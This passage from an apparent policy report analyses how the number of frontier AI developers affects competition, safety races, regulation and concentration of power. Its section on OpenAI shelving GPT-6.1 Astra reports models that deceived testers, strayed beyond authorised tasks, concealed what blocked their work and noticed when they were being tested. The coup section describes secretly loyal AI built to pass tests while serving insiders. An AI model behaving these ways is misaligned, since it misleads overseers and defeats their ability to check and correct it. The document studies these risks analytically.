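The same wait for approval hurts small developers more because they have less income to cover their costs. Reflection AI's lease from SpaceX costs $150 million a month, so a two-month wait would cost it $300 million in rent. Anthropic could keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

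How long developers wait for testing depends on how many people can do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI each release a model about every eight weeks. At that rate, five developers would produce about 32 models a year. A team that spent four weeks on each could review 13, so two teams would fall behind and three could keep up. Every two extra developers would require roughly one more team. An understaffed agency would therefore have a practical reason to prefer fewer developers.

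Licensing would probably be hardest on developers of open-weight models. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so cautious officials would want more certainty before approving an open-weight model. If they rejected Chinese models, US customers would have fewer frontier developers to choose from, although the number worldwide would not change.

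The SAFE AI Act could also increase the number of developers near the frontier. It would allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing new models. Limits that slowed only the three leaders would let followers catch up, as postponed training runs might in a bust. Chinese developers would gain most if the rules could not be enforced against them.

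### Whether incumbents want rules that keep rivals out

Large companies often gain from regulation that costs their rivals more than it costs them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. OpenAI had earlier given critics grounds for a similar charge by openly advocating licensing for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Licensing is the kind of rule most likely to favour companies with lawyers and a finished product.

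Supporters of the bills reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's legislature also tried to spare smaller companies in SB 53, its frontier AI law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, which the committee had added at $100 million to protect start-ups, rose to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

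The reply is mostly right about the written duties. It is weaker on licensing, where the main burden is waiting for approval, and on liability, where one lawsuit could ruin a company that would never have needed an auditor. It also doesn't hold for a start-up that succeeds, because an entrant has to cross every threshold on its way to the frontier, usually before its profits are secure.

Hashim and colleagues quote the signatories of a November statement, who said Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic's leaked bill doesn't fit that charge very well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the company's business interests won out, but bases this on the bill being too weak. A company can serve its own interests by asking for heavy rules that burden its rivals or light ones that spare itself. Only heavy rules would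 reduce the number of developers, and the leaked draft appears to propose light ones.

### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a useful natural experiment because it applied to large and small companies on the same day. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date, for purposes such as advertising, measuring traffic and hosting content.

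In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of web technology vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so vendor concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data, and Google's and Facebook's vendors gained relative share.

By the end of 2018, the changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared overall, persisting only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study is good evidence that a general rule can quickly favour large suppliers, but weaker evidence that the advantage lasts.

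The GDPR's effect on web vendors may not tell us much about frontier AI. Websites dropped vendors because the websites themselves could be liable for how a vendor used data, and a well-known vendor probably felt safer. But the US bills put most duties on the developer. The GDPR also gave small firms few exemptions, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on about five companies. A small web vendor could be cheap to run, so legal costs might be a large part of its budget, but they are not a large part of any frontier developer's budget.

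The parallel would be closer if the law made businesses responsible for the AI models they bought. A bank choosing between Claude and a cheaper model from an unfamiliar start-up might then behave much as the websites did.

### Merger control

Competition authorities have looked at many AI partnerships and mostly let them stand. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic. Amazon's investment fell outside its powers partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small, which is unlikely to be true now. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

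Microsoft hired staff from Inflection and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The UK's CMA ruled in September 2024 that the deal amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor in chatbots. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger in substance, but dropped the case after an EU court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals to it that they had no power to review themselves. Licence-and-hire deals can therefore count as mergers in law, but authorities may still be unable to review those involving small companies.

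Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI developers in January 2025. They warned that such partnerships could make it hard for a developer to change cloud supplier, and could give the investor sensitive information about a rival. The study did not undo any partnership.

Authorities would treat the purchase of one leader by another very differently. US merger guidelines from 2023 presume harm if a deal raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a market that ends up above 1,800. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. On Menlo's figures for business spending in 2026:

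- Anthropic buys OpenAI: 2 × 55 × 31 = 3,410 points
- Google buys OpenAI: 2 × 9 × 31 = 558 points
- A company with no sales of its own models buys OpenAI: no change

If Google bought OpenAI, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise by about 2,877 points, based on Similarweb's figures for chatbot visits in May. All the deals between leaders would be far over the limit, whichever data an authority uses.

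### Buying a developer that is about to fail

A merger between rivals can still be lawful if one of them would otherwise disappear. Under the US guidelines, the companies have to show that the failing firm probably can't meet its debts in the near future, that it can't reorganise in bankruptcy, and that it has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. EU and UK authorities apply similar tests.

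Heavy losses are not enough to qualify, and OpenAI, with about $130 billion in cash, would not qualify today. By the time a developer did, it might have missed a generation of models and lost many of its researchers, so the buyer would get much less.

The outcome would probably depend on whether another buyer could be found. A competition authority would prefer Microsoft, Nvidia or an investment fund to Google or Anthropic, because none of those three would be removing a rival at the frontier. There could still be objections to Microsoft or Nvidia, since they supply other developers and might favour the one they owned. But a sale to any of the three, like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, would leave the number of developers unchanged.

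In 2020, the CMA provisionally cleared Amazon's investment in the food-delivery company Deliveroo because the pandemic seemed likely to put Deliveroo out of business. Deliveroo's position improved within weeks, and the CMA eventually approved the investment on other grounds. Frontier AI changes at least as fast, so an authority would have good reason to be sceptical of a developer's claim that it is about to fail.

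Merger control matters most for developers that are healthy, or struggling but not failing. Most exits since 2023 happened because investors wouldn't fund another training run or because the company fell behind, and merger control can't prevent either.

### A merger led by the state

A government worried about security could decide that several competing projects are too hard to protect or waste scarce chips. Without nationalising any developer, it could make one project its main customer, reserve electricity and chips for it, require security clearances for the most capable models, and promise not to bring an antitrust case.

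The US government has encouraged consolidation in other industries. In 1919 the Navy did not want a British-controlled company to dominate radio, so it encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America, which took over the American Marconi company. In 1993 the Pentagon, the defence contractors' biggest customer, told them that spending cuts would leave room for far fewer of them. Companies merged, and the Defense Department later counted a fall from 51 major aerospace and defence contractors to five.

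Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of US government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs would join it more or less voluntarily. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could no longer train a model without the project's consent, the three would count as one independent developer, even if each kept its own brand, customers and share of revenue.

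A state-led merger of AI developers before 2030 seems unlikely without a war or a serious AI incident, but it could remove more developers in a month than the market has since 2023. The steps taken so far are much smaller. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on AI risks and began work on incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

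### Public money for extra developers

Many governments want a developer of their own, which works against consolidation. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build models that perform close to the world's best. It promised them about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) and planned to cut them to two by 2027. But the whole sum would pay for only about a week of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026. It can support a good national model, and perhaps a fast follower, but not a developer that stays within three months of the leaders.

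In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. A single developer with exclusive use of one site could carry out a training run like Grok 4's. Sharing the site among many universities and companies would be fairer, but would do less to create a frontier developer.

China supports its developers through national and local funds. In 2025, Z.ai raised money from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, and its best model is still within about six months of the leading one. It also had private backers, so it might have survived without the cities' help.

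Money doesn't help much if a developer can't buy chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Assuming its 75,000 chips ran at the speed of H100s, Alibaba could have used them to repeat Grok 4's training run in under seven months.

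A subsidy may also change who survives more than how many do. The Cournot example with a market size of 800 and a fixed cost of 64 had room for two firms. A third would earn only 50, so a government could keep it going with a subsidy of 14, or 22% of its fixed cost. But with three firms, the other two would also earn 50 each and could no longer cover their fixed costs. One of them would eventually leave unless someone subsidised it too.

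Government support for one developer takes less revenue from others if national markets are partly closed to one another. Chinese developers already sell to many customers who can't easily use Claude or ChatGPT, so supporting Z.ai takes little revenue from Anthropic. European and Korean developers, however, compete with American ones for the same buyers. Public money in Europe and Korea is more likely to add developers six months or more behind the frontier, where costs are lower, than at the frontier itself.

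## Safety governance with fewer developers

Competition authorities treat the loss of a competitor as a harm because customers usually pay more for less. It could still benefit safety, since a developer with fewer rivals has less reason to cut tests short to release first. Formal models of AI races mostly support this, but in several of them the number of developers matters less than how close the leaders are to each other and whether they can agree to slow down.

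### A race with two teams and with five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
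4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
5. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means that capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

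s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. This table shows the results of all three formulas at e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
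|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Risk is usually lower with fewer teams, except in the second row, where capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Five teams are safer than two in that case because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The difference matters little in practice here because both risks are small.

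Hostility between teams (e) increases the risk. When e rises from 0.5 to 1 at µ = 1, the risk for teams that know nothing about capabilities rises from 0% to 50% with two teams and from 60% to 80% with five. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually reduce the risk.

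### It matters which developer leaves

When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second-strongest. Its safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Extra teams raise the risk on average because they make a close second more likely, but two closely matched teams can be more dangerous than five with a clear leader. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the gap is 0.1, so at e = 0.5 the winner chooses s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap between the top two is 0.4, so at the same e the winner chooses s = 0.8 and the risk is 20%.

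If Moonshot or Z.ai dropped out, the gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would stay the same, and so would the risk in this version of the model. A merger of the second and third teams could increase the risk if it produced a stronger challenger. Since 2023, developers have mostly left the frontier by falling behind, so the most likely kind of consolidation would do the least to reduce competitive pressure on the leaders.

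Trailing developers could still be dangerous if falling behind makes them less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a short race game tended to make less safe choices. That pattern came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own results, whereas a real accident would also hurt other people. Each player faced a single rival throughout, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals would have changed their behaviour.

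*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between countries. If a country that is behind is fairly weak, or the rivalry is only moderate, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Removing a laggard might therefore improve safety a lot in a bitter race but very little in a milder one.

### Later models of the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, relaxes the 2013 model's assumption that the slightest lead wins everything. In their model, races are usually less dangerous when a small lead doesn't settle the result. Learning about rivals can then raise or lower the danger, because competitors who find they are far apart take more care, while those who find they are close cut corners on safety.

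*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

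In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer. It tends to make the result safer when there are few firms and riskier when there are many. This is one reason to favour consolidation that leaves the survivors well funded, and to be wary of consolidation caused by a general shortage of money.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of losing a competitor. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and slower progress leaves more time to learn how to make it safe.

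| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing for a prize that depends half as much on speed | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparisons between rows are informative. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. Even halving the value of being early lowers the risk slightly more than removing a lab does.

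Labs race in this model because each considers only its own share of the danger it adds and wants to take the commercial prize from the others. Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it: 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. The same formula also gives 0.25% for a single lab, so a monopolist would be as cautious as three labs bound by a rule.

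Restraint by one lab alone would reduce risk much less than the common rule. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace set by that rule, the other two would cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%, and the total risk would be 57%.

Gan assumes in these figures that extra labs add no danger of their own at a given speed. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, adding labs beyond three can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rose with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated.

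Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two rivals would slow down without a rule requiring it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms take a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would. Both stop by a definite point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may continue until disaster if they find out slowly or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh add in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and that either can happen in between. Hidden progress makes holding back harder, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds.

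So knowing about rivals reduces the danger in these two models but raises it in the 2013 one, probably because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Real developers do the same, so the later result seems a better guide to whether an agreement could last. The leading labs' unreleased models are an example of the hidden progress that makes restraint harder.

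All of these models assume that developers are rewarded for speed. A Lawfare critique of the idea of an AI race argues that AI competition has no finish line and that being first brings little lasting advantage. If that is right, the pressure to cut corners is smaller than the models imply, and so is the benefit of having fewer developers.

### Who pays for an accident

Concentration may let producers "better internalize" safety risks, as Vipra and Korinek put it, meaning that they bear more of the harm they cause. Suppose a serious accident costs the AI industry $100 billion in lost sales and everyone else $900 billion. One of three equal developers would bear about $33 billion, or 3.3% of the $1 trillion total. A monopolist would bear the whole $100 billion, or 10%, but outsiders would still bear the other 90%.

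In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when a monopolist would release a model at the right time for society. The developer's share of the bill for harm to outsiders must equal its share of the total gains to itself and its customers. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the gains, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it pays less, it has a reason to release too early, even with no rival.

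A quarter of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe would be $2.5 trillion, twice the valuation OpenAI last sought from private investors. A company of OpenAI's size would go bankrupt long before it had paid its share. Vipra and Korinek's argument is therefore stronger for moderate accidents that drive away a developer's customers than for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

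Choi and colleagues also look at two competing firms. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first to release gains a larger share of the market and when the firms' technologies are similar. Similarity matters because, if one firm's model turns out to be safe, the other's probably will too, and both then compete for the same customers. But competition can also make firms too slow, if each waits to learn from the other's release. Reducing the number of firms to two therefore doesn't reliably make them more cautious or more hasty.

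Vipra and Korinek also suggest that concentration could increase risk, because a few companies with monopoly profits could pay for larger models sooner than many companies with thin margins. But a monopolist usually sells less at a higher price, which would limit any harm that grows with use.

### Oversight of a few large companies

A regulator supervising three developers can keep inspectors at each one and learn its methods. Having fewer developers also makes agreements between them simpler, because three developers form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while eight form 28.

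The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, shows how quickly a small group can agree. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. They promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

The accord's signatories include all five American developers that pass the one-hundredth compute test. The three Chinese developers that pass it did not sign, and consolidation among American companies would not bring them in. The accord is also voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. Gan expects labs to respond to extra safety work partly by racing harder. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on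 speed lowers it to 4%.

Supervising fewer companies also has disadvantages. If five developers report how often their models deceive testers, a regulator can see which one is unusually bad and ask why the others do better. If there is only one developer, the regulator has to rely largely on that company's word about which precautions are possible and how long a proper test takes.

Shared flaws are another risk of having fewer developers. Vipra and Korinek warn that errors in one model can spread to all the products that other companies build on it, and that an attacker could affect all those products by tampering with the model's training data.

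- **One model serves everyone:** there is a 2% chance that all users lose service.
- **Five independent models each serve a fifth of users:** there is a 9.6% chance that at least a fifth of users lose service, but the chance that everyone does is about 3 in a billion.

The average number of users affected by failures is the same with one model as with five. Five models are still much safer for a hospital or bank that can switch when its usual supplier fails. This advantage is smaller than it would be if the models were independent, which they are far from being because developers use similar methods and data.

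A company can also become too important to stop. Vipra and Korinek point out that a provider could ruin businesses by cutting off their access to its model. A regulator that ordered a dangerous model offline would do the same damage, and the company would know it. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 55%, and rivals would probably not have enough spare chips to take over that much work at short notice. Vetting a model before release avoids part of the problem, because customers can keep using the old one, but it doesn't help if someone finds a flaw a year after release.

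Vipra and Korinek propose holding the leading developers to strict standards, much as governments do with public utilities, while keeping the market open to challengers. These goals partly conflict, since strict standards raise the cost of entry. The plan still looks better than relying on a few companies to be careful on their own.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The heads of the leading labs say they would like to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei published a call to pace the frontier. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported it, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back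 an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

An agreement between competitors can break the law even if its purpose is good. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The allegation is unproven, and public statements of support fall short of a deal, but the suit could still discourage the companies from saying anything more specific.

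In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position seems reasonable for safety research and testing standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs should cooperate on such research. Gan notes that US authorities already judge many joint research and standards projects by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition.

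A joint limit on development speed is more difficult because, to a competition lawyer, it looks like companies agreeing to hold back a better product. Guidance might not be enough to reassure the labs. The accord avoids this issue by leaving speed out, but a law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Three companies can reach a safety agreement more easily than eight, but they can also fix prices more easily, so antitrust authorities have more reason to distrust their meetings. A government limit on the pace of AI development would avoid most of this legal problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

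### What forecasters expect

Metaculus asked whether three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. In November 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 0.5%, and the question resolved No. Even if the accord had come in time, it might not have met the question's terms, because the companies agreed to monitor capabilities but didn't promise to limit them.

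A second question, Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, asks about joint work on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. Forecasters gave this 7% in November 2025 and 11% in June 2026, when 51 had taken part. A low forecast is to be expected because the question requires every lab to collaborate. If eight labs each had an independent 76% chance of collaborating, the chance that all eight would do so would be about 11%. With three labs, it would be about 44%. The labs' decisions aren't really independent, since collaboration takes at least two, but consolidation could raise the forecast a lot even if no lab became more cooperative.

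In June, forecasters on the same site also gave a 75% chance that a developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation, and a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting advanced AI before 2030.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a plan for voluntary consolidation. Under the plan, if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The charter cites concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

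In the 2013 model, the promise would take one team out of the race at the most dangerous moment and bring its enmity close to zero. That would be very valuable if OpenAI kept its word, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success. The promise also seems designed for a case in which one project is clearly ahead, whereas each of today's three leaders can believe that it will succeed first.

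It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quoted the charter as current policy in November 2025. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic a year later. Its investors would strongly object to helping a rival win, and an agreement to stop competing would face the same legal risk as an agreement to slow down.

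### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI showed some restraint on its own in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

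The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. It had no new flagship model to sell in October, its revenue was flat that month and the next, and rivals were close enough to benefit. A leading developer was thus able to hold back a finished model despite competition, which counts against the most pessimistic versions of the race argument.

OpenAI's reasons for holding back are much harder to determine. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product that business customers might have rejected. OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding models back in August, when Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that genuine fear might be the reason. Siegler also listed less flattering explanations, including runaway spending, a shortage of computing power and a wish to keep newcomers out.

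The delay was also short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work. The new model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also describes more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. That makes it harder to tell how much the extra weeks improved safety.

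One case can't show how the number of developers affects restraint, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with one rival or with ten. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since a shelved model makes news while one released despite worrying test results may never attract attention. A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally, where it could help build the next one.

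## Concentration of power with fewer developers

A cautious developer could still be dangerous if it became too powerful. Frontier developers have power over what AI costs and who can use it, over politics and the state, and over what AI systems will and won't do. If there were fewer developers, those that remained would probably have more of each kind of power. But the number of developers often matters less than who controls the chips, whether good open-weight models exist, and who makes the decisions inside each company.

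### Power over prices and access

In the Cournot model, the last few exits would hurt customers most. The gap between price and marginal cost widens by 12.5% when eight developers become seven, by 33% when three become two, and by 50% when two become one.

Open-weight models limit this power because anyone with enough chips can run them. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei accepted that they help, but argued that they mostly shift power to whoever has the most computing power, meaning the frontier labs and perhaps their hardware suppliers. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT Sloan, responds that hardware shortages are easy to see and that high prices attract investment in new capacity. Catalini also expects scarcity to favour a few suppliers in the short run, so the two disagree more about what happens after 2030 than before it.

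Big customers also have power. In the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, but, as Catalini recounts, Standard Oil supplied most of its oil traffic. When the railroad's affiliate moved into refining, John D. Rockefeller sent Standard's oil by rival lines, and Standard ended up with the affiliate's assets. A bank or software company with a lot of AI work could put similar pressure on Anthropic. The tactic worked only because there were rival railroads, so a customer needs at least two good suppliers to use it.

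Governments can also cut off access, whatever the number of developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. The British government then began to assess what Britain would lose without American frontier models, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If Washington restricted every American developer, having five rather than three would not help a British company, but the company could still use an open-weight model already on its own servers.

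### Power over politics and the state

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would bring, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). He proposed progressive taxation as the most obvious remedy, Fortune (2026) reported. A tax would reduce this influence even if the number of developers stayed the same.

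Competition between developers limits their profits, but it may not limit their political power much. Goldstein and Salib describe the four companies in their 2045 scenario as immensely powerful despite profit margins of about 1%. The four have automated roughly 6% of the world economy, and a government that relied on them to run its offices and armed forces would find it hard to defy them. If one of them spent 1% of its profit on politics, it would be spending $1 billion a year.

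When there are several developers, they can at least disagree in public. In July 2026, Microsoft organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Officials therefore heard more than one expert opinion, which they might not have if a single company had employed most of the experts. But when developers share an interest, such as lower taxes on AI, having more of them only makes the lobby bigger.

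States also have power over developers. Catalini points out that governments can buy, demand access to or nationalise whatever they consider vital, so the labs need to succeed, but not so much that a government intervenes. A company that came close to a monopoly might lose its independence, and its power would pass to whoever ran the government.

### Power over what AI systems do

Each developer decides which requests its models refuse, how they describe contested subjects and whose instructions they put first. For this kind of power, shares of use matter more than the number of developers. Eight developers pass the compute test, but OpenAI's choices alone affect about half of all visits to chatbot websites.

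A slanted model is easier to notice when there are competing models to compare it with. If five models summarise a politician's record and one leaves out a scandal, a journalist can find the omission by comparing the summaries. This doesn't work if all five leave it out, which could happen because they were trained on similar data or because the same government pressured every developer.

Open-weight models weaken this kind of power the most, because users can retrain them to behave differently. Users can also remove safeguards, which makes it easier to misuse a model for hacking or weapons. Axios quotes Amodei calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It is unclear who would decide which capabilities are dangerous, but an official or company with that job would have a good deal of power over what AI may do.

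### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a state. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and engineers can leak the plan. This is one reason coups are rare in established democracies. AI that could do all of these jobs would remove that protection, because people seizing power would no longer need others to cooperate.

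| Route | What happens | Does one developer have to be far ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI that obeys only that leader | No; any capable enough supplier will do |
| Secretly loyal AI | Insiders at a developer build AI that passes its tests but serves them, and the state uses it in critical systems | No, but relying on a single supplier makes it much easier |
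| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than anyone else for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design | Usually yes |

Having more developers could help a leader who wants openly loyal AI, because only one of them has to agree. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 51% with three developers and 17% with eight. Laws on how governments may use AI, and models trained to refuse illegal orders, are better protection than a large number of developers.

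The risk from secretly loyal AI depends partly on how many suppliers the state uses. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding such a loyalty in its models. A state with one supplier faces a 5% risk. If it uses three independent suppliers and requires at least two of their systems to agree before any critical action, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.7%, and those might be loyal to different people. Without such a rule, using three suppliers would be worse than using one, because the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%.

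Exclusive access is the route that depends most on consolidation. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer with a three-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can, which hardly seems enough to overpower a country. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would mean tasks about 90 times as long. A lead that looks safe today could therefore become dangerous even if no developer left the field. A few officials could also get exclusive access while several developers were still competing, if the government saw every new model months before the public did.

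The argument depends on AI being able to replace nearly everyone a coup needs. Armies and police forces still consist almost entirely of people, so a plotter with advanced AI would have to win them over or wait for large numbers of armed robots. This makes a complete takeover by AI alone hard to imagine before 2030. A plotter with exclusive access to advanced AI could still use it to help a conventional coup succeed, for example by disabling communications or identifying officers likely to resist.

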